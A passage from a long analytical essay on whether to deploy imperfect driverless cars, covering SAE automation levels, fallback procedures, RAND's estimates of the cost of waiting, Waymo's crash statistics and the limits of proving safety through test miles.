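# Deploying Imperfect Autonomous Systems: Engineering Perfection, Fallback Procedures and Law

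## The question and its terms

An autonomous system carries out a whole task without a person directing each step. Driverless taxis are the most familiar example. Their builders cannot foresee every situation they will meet, and the same is true of aircraft and software agents. Some engineers and lawyers hold that a company should deploy such a system anyway once it is good enough, and rely on fallback procedures and the law to deal with what it cannot handle. Others doubt that these will work when they are needed.

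When a driverless car reaches a junction whose traffic lights have lost power, there are three ways to deal with the problem. The developer can make the car good enough to judge the junction for itself, from who arrived first and who is edging forward. The car can stop, or ask a person somewhere else whether to go. Or lawmakers can write a rule that leaves less to judge. California's rule, according to the City of Fullerton's *Safety Tips*, is that a driver who comes to dead signals must stop, and may then proceed with caution when it is safe. Under an older text of the California Code, when two cars entered from different roads at the same time, the driver on the left usually had to give way.

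Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, mixes these approaches. *Autonomously navigating the real world* (Waymo, 2025) explains that the company's cars treat dark traffic signals as four-way stops but sometimes ask a person to confirm the choice. These requests backed up badly during the San Francisco blackout of December 2025. Developers generally program automated vehicles to stop when they are unsure, Fortune (2025) reported. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina who has written for more than a decade about how safe these cars need to be, called such road conditions unusual but foreseeable. If he is right, dead lights are one of the easier cases, because someone anticipated them and wrote a rule.

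### The vocabulary

Most of the terms come from SAE International, an engineers' association that publishes vehicle standards. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines an automated driving system (ADS) as the hardware and software that together can do the whole task of driving on a sustained basis. That task includes steering, controlling speed, watching the road and planning manoeuvres, but not choosing the destination. An ADS may work only in certain places or weather, or only at certain speeds or times of day. These conditions are called its operational design domain.

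SAE sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5, and the difference that matters most for deployment is who must take over when something goes wrong. At Levels 1 and 2, a human driver does part of the driving and supervises the rest, so the car has no automated driving system (ADS). At Level 3, the ADS drives, but a person must be ready to step in, and the system can keep driving for at least several seconds after it requests help. At Level 4, the ADS must be able to bring the car to a stable stop by itself. SAE's examples of Level 4 include a driverless taxi that serves one mapped area. A Level 5 ADS meets the same requirement but isn't restricted to a limited domain.

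The SAE standard defines fallback narrowly, as the response to a system failure or to leaving the operational design domain. Either a person takes over the driving, or the person or the ADS brings the car to a stop. The dispute over deployment requires a broader definition, covering whatever happens when the system fails or reaches its limits, whether it stops, hands over to a person or carries out a set procedure. SAE treats driving and fallback as distinct functions, and a system that can do one may be unable to do the other.

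A minimal risk condition is a stable, stopped state that lowers the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. Critics have called the term ambiguous, in Stanford CIS (2022) and elsewhere, because it can mean stopping on the shoulder, at a depot or in the car's current lane.

Remote assistance is information or advice that a person elsewhere gives to a driverless vehicle when its automated driving system (ADS) meets a situation it cannot manage. If the helper steered or braked in real time, that would be remote driving. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical case in which a car reaches a construction site outside its operational design domain, calls an operator, gets guidance through the site and then carries on alone.

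"Edge case" is the term people use most loosely. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, notes in his slides (Koopman (2026)) that it used to mean an extreme value or a boundary condition. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, he now applies it to anything under-represented in the system's training data, however common that thing is in the world. This definition is reasonable for an engineer who has to fix the training. It implies, as he accepts, that every mistake not caused by broken equipment is an edge case.

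That meaning is too wide for deciding whether to deploy, because it groups unforeseeable situations with ones a developer should have covered. It is more useful to define an edge case as a situation that is both rare and new to the system. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) complained in November 2026 of "recurring incursions" by Waymo's cars into active construction zones. Freeway roadworks are neither rare nor new to the system, so the DMV was describing a common situation handled badly. The long tail is the very large number of situations that are each rare but together make up a notable share of what a system meets.

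### The argument for deployment

Different writers supply different parts of the argument. Put together, it runs:

1. Waiting costs lives, or other benefits.
2. Nobody can build a perfect system, or prove that a system is perfect.
3. A fallback can take over what the system cannot handle.
4. Rules can reduce what the system must handle, and can assign responsibility for the rest.
5. So developers should deploy the system, with those fallbacks and rules in place, before it is perfect.

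Nidhi Kalra, an information scientist, argued for the first two premises in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016), a commentary published by RAND, an American research organisation. Crashes in the United States then killed about 30,000 people a year and injured more than 2 million, and Kalra attributed most of this to human error. Kalra argued that waiting for perfect machines keeps far-from-perfect people driving, a trade-off that RAND later put into a numerical model. Smith shares this worry, and Stanford CIS's *Autonomous cars aren't perfect, but how safe must they be?* quotes him as saying that we should be concerned about automated vehicles but "terrified about today's drivers". Brad Templeton, a writer on driverless cars, argues in *The utilitarian math overwhelming says we should be aggressive in robocar development* that people, who normally have to justify risk,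 should here have to justify caution too.

All of this depends on net risk, the total expected harm with the system in use compared with that without it. Delay leads to more deaths only if the system is already safer than the drivers it would replace, or if early use makes it safer sooner. Kalra suggested that cars "not quite as safe as human drivers" might save more lives overall if developers learned quickly from having them on the road, though she also thought a public backlash after a crash could stop the industry.

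Smith (2012), in *Driving at Perfection*, summed up the engineering case against expecting perfection: "Systems fail." Safety is also hard to prove. Kalra estimated that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that it kills no more often than human drivers do. Driving day and night, 100 cars would need more than 12 years to cover that distance, and 10,000 cars about six weeks. Crashes of all kinds are far more frequent than deaths, so measuring their rate takes less driving. Smith, in *The Reasonable Self-Driving Car*, put the distance needed at over 700,000 miles, at 99 per cent confidence. He inferred that developers may need a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, which draws on more than road tests. If testing cannot prove perfection in advance, it also struggles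 to prove the more modest claim on which the case for deployment depends, that the car is better than a person.

On the third premise, Templeton's *Regulating Robocar Safety* compares cars to Google's early servers. Google bought cheap components, expected them to fail and arranged for others to take over, when the usual practice was to buy expensive components that seldom failed. A dead disk needed no immediate attention, and staff replaced it later. Templeton reports that many people think cars should work this way. The comparison holds for a dead sensor or a crashed computer but is weaker for a misread scene, because a broken disk is easy to detect, while a car that has misunderstood a junction may give no sign of it.

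The fourth premise covers two kinds of rule. Some, like California's rule for dead traffic signals, simplify the decision at the junction. Others assign responsibility, which influences what a company does beforehand to avoid liability. Slides by Smith describe a rule of the second kind, from a model act of the US Uniform Law Commission. Under it, an "automated driving provider" identifies itself to the state, represents that its vehicle can comply with the vehicle code, and counts as the legal driver until a human deliberately ends the automated trip. Templeton thinks ordinary tort law, the law of compensation for harm, already gives large developers enough reason to take safety seriously.

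### The reply

Critics begin with the number of possible cases. Ed Olson, chief executive of the driverless-vehicle company May Mobility, told Tech Brew (2026) that the variety of edge cases is theoretically infinite, giving the example of a person walking down the street with a disco ball. Koopman agrees that the supply is infinite for practical purposes. Motional, which builds automated vehicles, concedes that it is impossible to devise a protocol for every edge case.

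This alone proves less than it seems to, because an endless list of situations can carry little total risk if most of them are rare enough or harmless enough. People also face the same endless list when they drive. Koopman himself says the safety question is whether developers can catch enough cases that people will accept the remaining risk, not whether they can catch every one. He doubts they can, because the risks from a long tail of rare events add up.

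The more damaging objection is that the car may not recognise the situation it is in. A fallback starts only if something triggers it, and a rule helps only if the car can tell that it applies. Koopman's example is a stop sign with a person's hand on the pole. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the car should stop, let the pedestrian cross if they want to, and then go. If a construction worker is holding the pole, the car should stay put until the worker turns the sign round to "slow". Any good training set will include pedestrians, poles and stop signs, but the right behaviour depends on how they combine. A car that gets this wrong may not ask for help either, since machine-learning systems tend to be over-confident in situations they have not learned.

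Waymo's record in November 2026 gives the objection some support. California Highway Patrol cars sometimes hold back freeway traffic by weaving slowly across all the lanes with their lights on, and a Waymo car tried to drive past patrol cars doing this. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* describes the incident and a recall later that month, which also covered junctions where police or city workers direct traffic by hand. At a junction with dead traffic lights, the four-way-stop procedure is wrong once an officer steps in to direct traffic. A car that has not understood the officer's role will still follow that procedure, with no reason to stop or call anyone.

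So premises 3 and 4 need two conditions. The fallback and the rule reduce risk to the extent that the system detects when it needs them. They must also work during correlated failure, when many machines fail at once from one cause. For example, a power cut can send a whole fleet to the same few helpers. Most of the disagreement is about how often either condition fails, which is an empirical question.

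### Where people stand

In *The Reasonable Self-Driving Car*, Smith describes two extreme standards of reasonable safety. One requires self-driving cars to do better than human drivers on average, and so allows some deaths that a human would have avoided. The other requires them to match a perfect human driver in every manoeuvre, and so rules out cars that could reduce total deaths.

Few people defend literal perfection. The boasts that Smith criticised in 2012, among them that the car "always does the right thing", came from people close to Google's project. Koopman, a stern critic of the industry, calls it unrealistic to expect remote assistance to be perfect. Smith's test for liability is still close to the stricter standard. As Stanford CIS's *Setting the standard of liability for self-driving cars* summarises it, a car performs unreasonably if a human driver or a comparable automated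 system could have done better in the same circumstances. Smith (2019) separates safety judged before deployment from safety judged after it, and the two standards can coexist because each can apply at a different stage. A regulator could allow a fleet on the road because it is safer than the average driver, and a court could still hold the company liable for a crash that a human would have avoided.

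Those closest to the first extreme want a modest margin over human performance. Kalra thought it sensible to allow the cars once they are judged safer than the average driver, and Templeton hopes for "a very nice margin". The standard then depends heavily on which humans the cars are compared with. *Better Than Whom?*, from the automated-vehicle newsletter Changing Lanes, points out that the general driving population includes drunk and texting drivers, so a car can beat the average and still drive worse than someone sober and attentive. According to the newsletter's *Ten Times Safer*, United Nations working documents and Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 use a "competent and careful" human instead.

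Others first want proof that the vehicles can handle specific difficult situations. De Freitas, Censi, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *From driverless dilemmas to more practical commonsense tests for automated vehicles*, favour practical tests of driving behaviour. *A Reasonable Driver Standard for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2023) argues that comparing a fleet's total losses with those of human drivers is useful for long-term evaluation but gives weak support to a decision about deploying soon. California's DMV demanded proof of competence in specific situations in November 2026, after Waymo's cars were already in service. It barred Waymo from the state's freeways until the company shows that its cars can safely handle construction zones and emergency vehicles, as the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports.

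The third current position is staged release, which companies practise whatever else they believe. Waymo starts with closed-course trials, then moves to phased testing on public roads (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Templeton compares supervised testing to teenagers learning to drive with an instructor who lets them make minor mistakes and corrects the major ones. Companies can also return to an earlier stage. After the California order, Waymo suspended its freeway service in other states too but kept carrying passengers on surface streets.

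## What waiting costs

While Waymo's freeway service is suspended, some of its passengers will presumably make the same trips with human drivers. If human drivers crash more often than Waymo's cars, the delay hurts people. The first premise of the case for deployment is that such delays add up to many deaths.

### The RAND model

The best-known estimate comes from *The Enemy of Good*, a RAND study (Kalra and Groves, 2017) that compares three rules for when to let the public buy driverless cars. The loosest allows sales once the cars are 10 per cent safer than the average human driver. The other two require them to be 75 or 90 per cent safer, which some would call nearly perfect. Over a distance on which average drivers would kill ten people, cars that are 10 per cent safer would kill nine, and cars that are 90 per cent safer would kill one.

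For any one year the sum amounts to

deaths = M × [(1 − s) × h + s × a]

where M is the total distance Americans drive, s is the share of it that automated cars cover, and h and a are the death rates per mile of human and automated driving. If automation leaves M and h unchanged, the lives saved that year are M × s × (h − a). Early release means a smaller gap between h and a at first, but s starts growing years sooner.

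Nobody knows these quantities decades ahead, and RAND's *Autonomous Vehicle Safety Scenario Explorer* (2017), an online tool for exploring different futures, calls the factors behind them "deeply uncertain". Kalra and Groves therefore ran 500 scenarios, varying how fast buyers give up conventional cars, how fast automated cars improve, how much automation changes the amount people drive, and whether conventional cars get safer too. The share of scenarios in which a result holds is not its probability, because the researchers chose which scenarios to run.

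They also expected the cars to improve with use. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) explains that the cars' software learns largely from experience with varied roads, weather and situations. At the time, only small test fleets with safety drivers were collecting that experience, and a large public fleet would collect it much faster.

Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save "hundreds of thousands" of lives* reports that releasing the vehicles when they are 10 per cent safer than human drivers, rather than waiting, could prevent thousands of deaths over 15 years and hundreds of thousands over 30. Early release saved more lives in nearly all the conditions the researchers tried over 15 years, and in all of them over 30. In some cases, waiting led to more than half a million additional deaths.

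RAND published two of the scenarios in detail. In one, cars that are 10 per cent safer go on sale in 2020, become about 90 per cent safer by 2035 and cover 80 per cent of American miles after 40 years. They save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the other, the cars are already nearly perfect when they go on sale in 2040. Buyers trust them more, so they reach the same 80 per cent in only 30 years, but they save 580,000 lives by 2070. The early cars become nearly perfect only five years before the late ones go on sale, so faster learning explains just part of the difference. Much of it arises because replacing a country's cars takes decades, and the early policy starts 20 years sooner.

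### A worked example

An example with invented numbers helps show how much depends on learning. Suppose human drivers would kill 1,000 people a year if they did all the driving. Under early release, cars that are 10 per cent safer go on sale at once. Under the waiting policy, cars that are 90 per cent safer go on sale at the start of year 16 and immediately cover 70 per cent of miles. The immediate switch favours waiting, because real buyers would take longer.

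| Years | Automated share of miles after early release | Safety margin if use speeds up improvement | Lives saved | Safety margin if it does not | Lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 10% | 10% | 50 | 10% | 50 |
| 6–10 | 30% | 50% | 750 | 10% | 150 |
| 11–15 | 50% | 90% | 2,250 | 10% | 250 |
| 16–20 | 70% | 90% | 3,150 | 90% | 3,150 |
| Total | | | 6,200 | | 3,600 |

Each entry for lives saved is 5,000 deaths (five years' worth) multiplied by the share and the margin. Waiting saves 3,150 lives in both cases, all in the last five years.

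If use speeds up improvement, early release saves 3,050 more lives than waiting. Only 50 of those are saved in the first five years, when the cars are barely safer than human drivers and few people have one. If use does not speed up improvement, engineers produce the safer car in year 16 under either policy, and early release saves just 450 more lives. Small errors can reverse a difference of that size. If the first cars turn out to be 10 per cent more dangerous than human drivers, early release causes 450 additional deaths before year 16 instead of preventing 450, and waiting saves more lives. Waiting also saves more lives if an early crash frightens buyers, so that the automated share in the last five years is 50 per cent instead of 70.

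Kalra and Groves found something similar. The policies were roughly equal only when the cars improved rapidly without wide use, which they considered implausible. Extra driving could also cancel the benefit, since a car that is 10 per cent safer stops saving lives once it drives about 11 per cent more miles than it replaces.

The model assumes the 10 per cent margin, which developers still have to achieve. RAND's article supported its optimism with the statistic that human error causes more than 90 per cent of crashes. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, examined that reasoning in 2020 in *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes*. It concluded that sharper perception and the absence of drunk or sleeping drivers would by themselves prevent only about a third of crashes, and that preventing the rest would depend on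 how developers program the cars to behave. RAND disclosed that Kalra's husband co-founded Nuro, a driverless-vehicle company, and said that neither he nor his employers had influenced the work.

### The record since 2020

Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, the year RAND's early scenario begins. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas. The benchmark uses police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles on surface streets, weighted towards the districts where Waymo drives most. Waymo raises the human figure for injury crashes because drivers fail to report about 32 per cent of them. It can't adjust the benchmark for the time of day, and none of the five areas gets much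 snow.

The company chose this method, but it works from crash reports that federal rules oblige it to file, and anyone can download the data. In an outside check for IIHS, *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the federal crash reports and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each incident. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that about 22 per cent of 736 crashes on public roads between 2021 and 2024 with the automation switched on met that standard, and that Waymo's cars had 64 of these in driverless operation, over about 50 million miles. Collision Repair Mag's *Autonomous Advancement* reports a rate of 1.28 per million miles for Waymo, against 4.06 for human drivers.

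| Outcome | Driverless Waymo cars, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death (Waymo) | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any reported injury (Waymo) | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle (Waymo) | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Police-reportable crash (IIHS) | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% | 60–76% |

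The intervals follow from the crash counts, if crashes are independent random events and the human rate is exact. They allow for luck and nothing else. The first is wide because it rests on three crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. The second rests on about 183 where they would have had 1,024, so the benchmark would have to be more than five times too high before Waymo's advantage in injury crashes disappeared. I would call that strong evidence about injuries on these streets. ​

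Minor crashes fall less than serious ones, and the reduction varies by city. IIHS found that Waymo had 76 per cent fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers in Phoenix and 71 per cent fewer in Los Angeles, but only 35 per cent fewer in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4 per cent higher. These figures may understate Waymo's advantage, because the researchers counted every Waymo crash that should have been reported, while human drivers fail to report many of theirs.

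The reduction in crashes also varies by type. Waymo counts 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, where human drivers would have had 404. For front-to-rear crashes the figures are 88 and 169, a much smaller reduction. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91 per cent less often than human drivers did, while other vehicles ran into them from behind 40 per cent less often, since a car's own driving has only a limited effect on the driver behind.

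Driverless taxis often travel with nobody inside to be hurt, which explains part of the injury gap. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), a single-author preprint covering all the operators that file federal reports, found that the car was empty in about half of driverless crashes. Someone was hurt in 28 per cent of the driverless crashes Jang compared, against 66 per cent of the human ones. Excluding empty cars raised the driverless figure to 44 per cent, which removes about 42 per cent of the difference. These figures measure how severe crashes are, not how often they happen. Waymo replies that its injury figures include people outside the car, and that airbag deployments, which happen whether or not anyone is aboard, show a similar reduction. The airbag figures are a good answer, but empty miles still make a taxi look safer in any comparison per mile, because private drivers' cars are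 never empty on the road.

Waymo claims that its cars have spared at least 841 people from injury. It calculated this by subtracting actual injury crashes from expected ones and counting one person per crash. Waymo assumes that every mile its cars drove replaced a mile of average human driving, but some passengers would otherwise have taken a train or stayed at home.

### Deaths, and other companies' cars

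Waymo publishes no separate comparison for deaths, because it has not driven far enough for a statistically meaningful one. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) puts the American rate at about one death per 74 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would cause three or four deaths over the distance Waymo has driven. A fleet twice as safe would cause about two, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

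The fall in serious injuries makes a fall in deaths likely. Waymo has also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. Koopman and Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, doubt that anyone can safely use milder crashes to predict deaths. A faulty software update could cause a cluster of severe crashes before the company withdrew it, and years of ordinary driving provide little evidence of how likely such a correlated failure is.

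Waymo's record is also weak evidence about other companies. Chen and Shladover (2024), in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, compared early driverless operations in San Francisco and found that Cruise, then a rival driverless-taxi company, crashed more often per mile than Waymo. Each company had driven about a million miles or less. Differences in software, sensors and release timing can evidently produce different results.

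Outsiders can't make the comparison for most companies, because federal rules require companies to report crashes but not mileage. IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, which voluntarily discloses its mileage. The crash reports are also easy to misread. Jang found that Waymo and Cruise fill in the operator-type field differently, so a researcher who selects driverless crashes in the most obvious way gets 455 Waymo incidents and one from all other companies combined.

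Waymo's future performance is uncertain for similar reasons. Its totals combine many software versions, and the company is moving to new cities and a new vehicle. According to Quartz (2026), analysts caution that the cars have driven only on urban roads mapped in advance. The record is good evidence of how the cars will perform in similar conditions, but weaker evidence of how they will perform in snow or on freeways.

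Waymo's cars appear to have been far more than 10 per cent safer than human drivers, so their record does not test the RAND scenario in which companies release cars that are only slightly better. Uptake has also been tiny, with Waymo's entire driverless mileage amounting to less than 0.01 per cent of the 3.2 trillion miles that Americans drove in 2022.

The evidence on learning is ambiguous. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that researchers found an 80 per cent reduction in injury crashes after 7.1 million Waymo miles. After 271 million miles, the figure is 82 per cent. The two figures are hard to compare because the early estimate was less precise, the benchmark has changed, and the fleet has spread to new places, where keeping the same margin may itself have required learning. On this record, delaying Waymo's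 existing service would probably lead to more injuries, but the case for releasing a barely better car still rests on the model.

### What a lower total can hide

Koopman and Widen agree that automated cars should do no more harm overall than human drivers, but they argue that this is not enough. In one of their examples, road deaths fall by half, but every remaining victim is a child getting on or off a school bus. In another, pedestrian deaths fall by 90 per cent, but all those that remain happen because automated cars roll through stop signs. Few people would accept either outcome, although both save lives. A European Commission ethics report they cite says that no category of road user should face more risk than before, even if the total falls.

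In Waymo's figures, injury crashes fell by 93 per cent for pedestrians, 86 per cent for cyclists and 82 per cent for motorcyclists, so the cars have not made passengers safer at the expense of these groups. The figures don't separately list smaller groups, such as road workers or children near school buses, for whom a specific defect would matter most.

The stop-sign case raises a different problem. A good average is a reason to have the fleet on the road, but not to leave a known and fixable defect alone. Defenders of early release can accept this, because a company can keep the rest of its service running while it repairs the defect or avoids the roads where it matters, as Waymo now does with freeways. The net-risk objection is therefore a strong argument against using the total as the only test, but a much weaker one against early release.

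The objection to early release is stronger when the first cars are less safe than human drivers because, as Koopman and Widen point out, releasing them endangers today's road users for the benefit of future ones. RAND's 10 per cent rule avoids this on average. Kalra had earlier suggested that cars not quite as safe as people might still save lives in the long run, but releasing such cars would put today's road users in more danger.

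They also warn of a "risk subsidy". Suppose a company fits automatic emergency braking to its automated cars and compares them with a human fleet in which many older cars lack it. The braking could account for the whole improvement, and could even hide that the automated driver is worse than a person in the same car. Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re tested for this using insurance claims. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars had 88 per cent fewer property-damage claims and 92 per cent fewer bodily-injury claims than the overall driving population, and 86 and 90 per cent fewer than drivers of recent models, which have more safety equipment. Newer equipment therefore explains very little of Waymo's advantage.

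### Public tolerance

A public backlash after an early crash could lead to more deaths than the early cars prevent. Because of this risk, Kalra concluded in 2017 that the right moment for release is probably somewhere between slightly better than average and nearly perfect, which is more cautious than her model's results alone would suggest. In the model, a backlash lowers s for years. Any estimate of how likely a backlash is, or how long it would last, is a guess. The California order shows that regulators can respond to a problem by restricting a service without ending it.

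People may also demand more of machines than of drivers, though the survey evidence is thin. In 2018 work cited by Koopman and Widen, Liu and colleagues found that people might tolerate automated cars four to five times as safe as human drivers, but that broad acceptance would take cars a hundred times as safe. Four times as safe means 75 per cent fewer deaths, which is RAND's middle threshold. A hundred times as safe means 99 per cent fewer, a stricter threshold than any Kalra and Groves modelled. Waymo's cars, with 82 per cent fewer injury crashes, are between five and six times as safe by that measure. If people apply the same multiples to injuries, Waymo's fleet is safe enough to be tolerated but far from safe enough for broad acceptance.

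People may act differently from how they answer surveys. In Houston, more than 100,000 people rode with Waymo in the six months before it opened the service to everyone. But pedestrians, unlike passengers, don't choose the risk. People also disagree on principle. Someone who cares only about the number of deaths will see a hundredfold standard as a deadly mistake, but someone who thinks the public is entitled to set the terms on which companies put it at risk will give the demand some weight even if it leads to more deaths.

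### Harms and remedies outside the count

Crash statistics miss some of the harm. An opinion piece in Streetsblog lists robotaxis blocking ambulances, blocking bike lanes and passing school buses. Waymo says its figures include any crash in which another vehicle hits one of its stopped cars, but that doesn't cover a patient who waits longer for an ambulance. Streetsblog gives no estimate of the injuries or deaths involved, so we can't subtract them from the benefit or establish net risk from the crash record alone.

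Some people would rather put the effort into safer roads, lower speed limits or better equipment for ordinary cars. Waymo answers that society doesn't have to choose, since private investors pay for its cars and safer roads would help those cars too. Legislators and regulators still have limited time, however. Waymo also says that automatic emergency braking prevents about half of the crashes in which a car runs into the one ahead, and that these are only about a quarter of all crashes. By those figures, braking systems prevent roughly one crash in eight, while Waymo's cars prevent about four in five injury crashes. But this comparison is per vehicle. Carmakers can fit braking systems to every new car they sell, while Waymo's fleet drives too small a share of the country's miles to prevent many of its crashes yet.

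## Edge cases and the limits of testing

Waymo's crash record is good evidence that its cars injure fewer people than human drivers do on the same streets, but the cars may still have dangerous faults that nobody has found. The second premise of the case for deployment is that nobody can build a perfect system or prove that one is perfect. How much this matters depends on which faults testing can find and how quickly.

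### What people call an edge case

Some situations are rare but familiar. Most drivers know, for example, that spilled oil or sand can make a dry road slippery. Koopman compares such events to lottery prizes. The odds of winning the Powerball grand prize are about 1 in 292 million, so someone who studied a million tickets would almost certainly not see a grand prize winner, even though winning tickets come from the same lottery as losing ones. Training data can miss rare road events in the same way.

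A boundary condition lies at the extreme of a range, or where a system should switch from one behaviour to another. A car trained on dry and rainy days may have no data on a road still damp after rain, and could arbitrarily drive as if it were either dry or raining.

Other situations are completely new to the system. Koopman, for example, has seen stop signs at naval air stations where drivers must wait for jet fighters to cross.

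Many of the failures that reach the news occur when a system handles a common situation badly. Koopman's team found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its developers had trained it on data without rain or construction zones, where people often wear yellow. Tech Brew makes the same point about Waymo's trouble with school buses, and NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator, makes it about emergency scenes.

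Edge cases that developers can anticipate need different remedies from those they can't. For the first kind, developers can collect more data on school buses, stage an oil spill on a closed course, and simulate every degree of dampness. None of this helps with a situation nobody has imagined. *Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018) notes that closed courses and simulators test only "things you have thought of".

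Koopman complains that companies use "edge case" to deflect embarrassing news, as if rare situations didn't threaten safety. He objects that risk depends on severity as well as frequency, and that a dangerous mistake is a safety problem even if nobody gets hurt. His own definition is wide enough to cover almost every mistake a car makes, so a company that calls its latest mistake an edge case is nearly always right, but that doesn't excuse the mistake. The label does give the company some excuse under the narrower definition, so a company using it in that sense should have to show that the situation was both rare and new.

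### How many miles are enough

Kalra's estimate of 275 million miles comes from a 2016 RAND report, Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety*. American drivers then killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles, so the chance of a death in any one mile was 0.0000000109. Call the chance of getting through a mile without a death R. The chance of getting through n miles is R multiplied by itself n times, and a fleet reaches confidence C that it is at least as safe as human drivers when

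n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

To show with 95 per cent confidence that an autonomous fleet is less deadly than human drivers, whose rate is 0.0000000109 deaths per mile, the fleet would have to drive about 3 / 0.0000000109, or 275 million, miles without killing anyone. The 95 per cent means that a fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers would have only a 5 per cent chance of driving that far without a death.

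Even a fleet 80 per cent safer than human drivers would have only about a 55 per cent chance of passing this test by completing 275 million miles without a death. One death raises the distance required to about 435 million miles, and a second raises it to about 578 million.

Kalra and Paddock also calculated the distances for harder questions and for less serious outcomes.

| What the driving should show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
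|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than the human rate, if none occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The fleet's own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is 20% below the human rate, with an 80% chance of detecting it | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Measuring a death rate requires many miles of driving because deaths are rare. Researchers have to observe about 96 deaths to estimate the rate to within 20 per cent. If autonomous cars are only 5 per cent safer than human drivers, showing it takes 215 billion miles.

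The distances in the table all looked unreachable in 2016, when Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. Waymo's 271.3 million driverless miles now exceed every distance listed for injuries and crashes. 新浪汽车's *Alphabet首席执行官：Waymo自动驾驶里程已超过3亿英里* (2026) reports that Alphabet's chief executive put the total above 300 million in October. The company adds about 50 million miles a quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026), and at that pace 8.8 billion miles would take 44 years.

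Passing 275 million miles does not settle how Waymo's death rate compares with that of human drivers, because the calculation requires that there were no deaths over that distance, and Waymo publishes no separate count of them. The human rate used in the calculation also covers motorcycles, heavy trucks and every kind of American road, whereas Waymo has driven mostly on city streets in warm places. The human rate also changes over time. It fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. At the more recent rate that Koopman and Widen use, one death per 74 million miles, the required distance is only about 222 million miles.

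Other fleets have driven far fewer miles. Tesla claims 10 million for its robotaxis, but Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that the company has not made clear whether this includes supervised driving. Even if all those miles were driverless and nobody died, this would be little evidence that the robotaxis are safer than human drivers, because a fleet with the average human driver's fatality rate would have about a 90 per cent chance of driving that far without a death.

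A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion from December 2025, objects that RAND's assumed test fleet of 100 cars is arbitrary. If 100,000 cars each drove for an hour a day, 250 days a year, they would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. The arithmetic is right, but a fleet that large would already be in public use, so its death rate could be measured only after the decision to deploy, by exposing the public to the risk.

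### What a software update does to the evidence

The formula assumes that the chance of a death per mile stays the same. Developers change their software often, and each change could raise or lower that chance. If Waymo had to demonstrate the safety of every new version separately, it would need to keep its software unchanged for more than 16 months to drive 275 million miles. It would also have to leave known defects in place, since repairing one would restart the count.

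Developers can reasonably carry test evidence over from one version of the software to the next, because most of the software stays the same and they can rerun old scenarios in simulation to check that an update has not broken anything. But the safety case then depends on those reruns, which cover only the situations that someone has recorded or imagined.

In another message in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a safety researcher suggests a more realistic way to use mileage. The researcher points out that nobody builds a car without taking many precautions, so developers have grounds for confidence before the first mile. They can then ask how much the driving adds to that confidence.

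Suppose engineers believe that a new version is either ten times safer than human drivers or, because of a hidden flaw, twice as deadly. Before release, they put the chance of the flaw at 10 per cent. After 100 million miles without a death, that chance falls to about 1.4 per cent. If they had started at 50 per cent, it would still be about 11 per cent. Prior confidence greatly reduces the test driving needed, but only if the evidence behind it is sound, and outsiders usually cannot inspect that evidence.

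### Ten faults or a hundred thousand

Mileage measures how often a car fails. How quickly its makers can improve it depends on how many different kinds of failure there are.

Two cars might each fail once per million miles, one from 10 kinds of fault and the other from 100,000, with all the kinds in each car equally likely. Fixing ten kinds in each car would eliminate the first car's failures but reduce the second's by 0.01 per cent.

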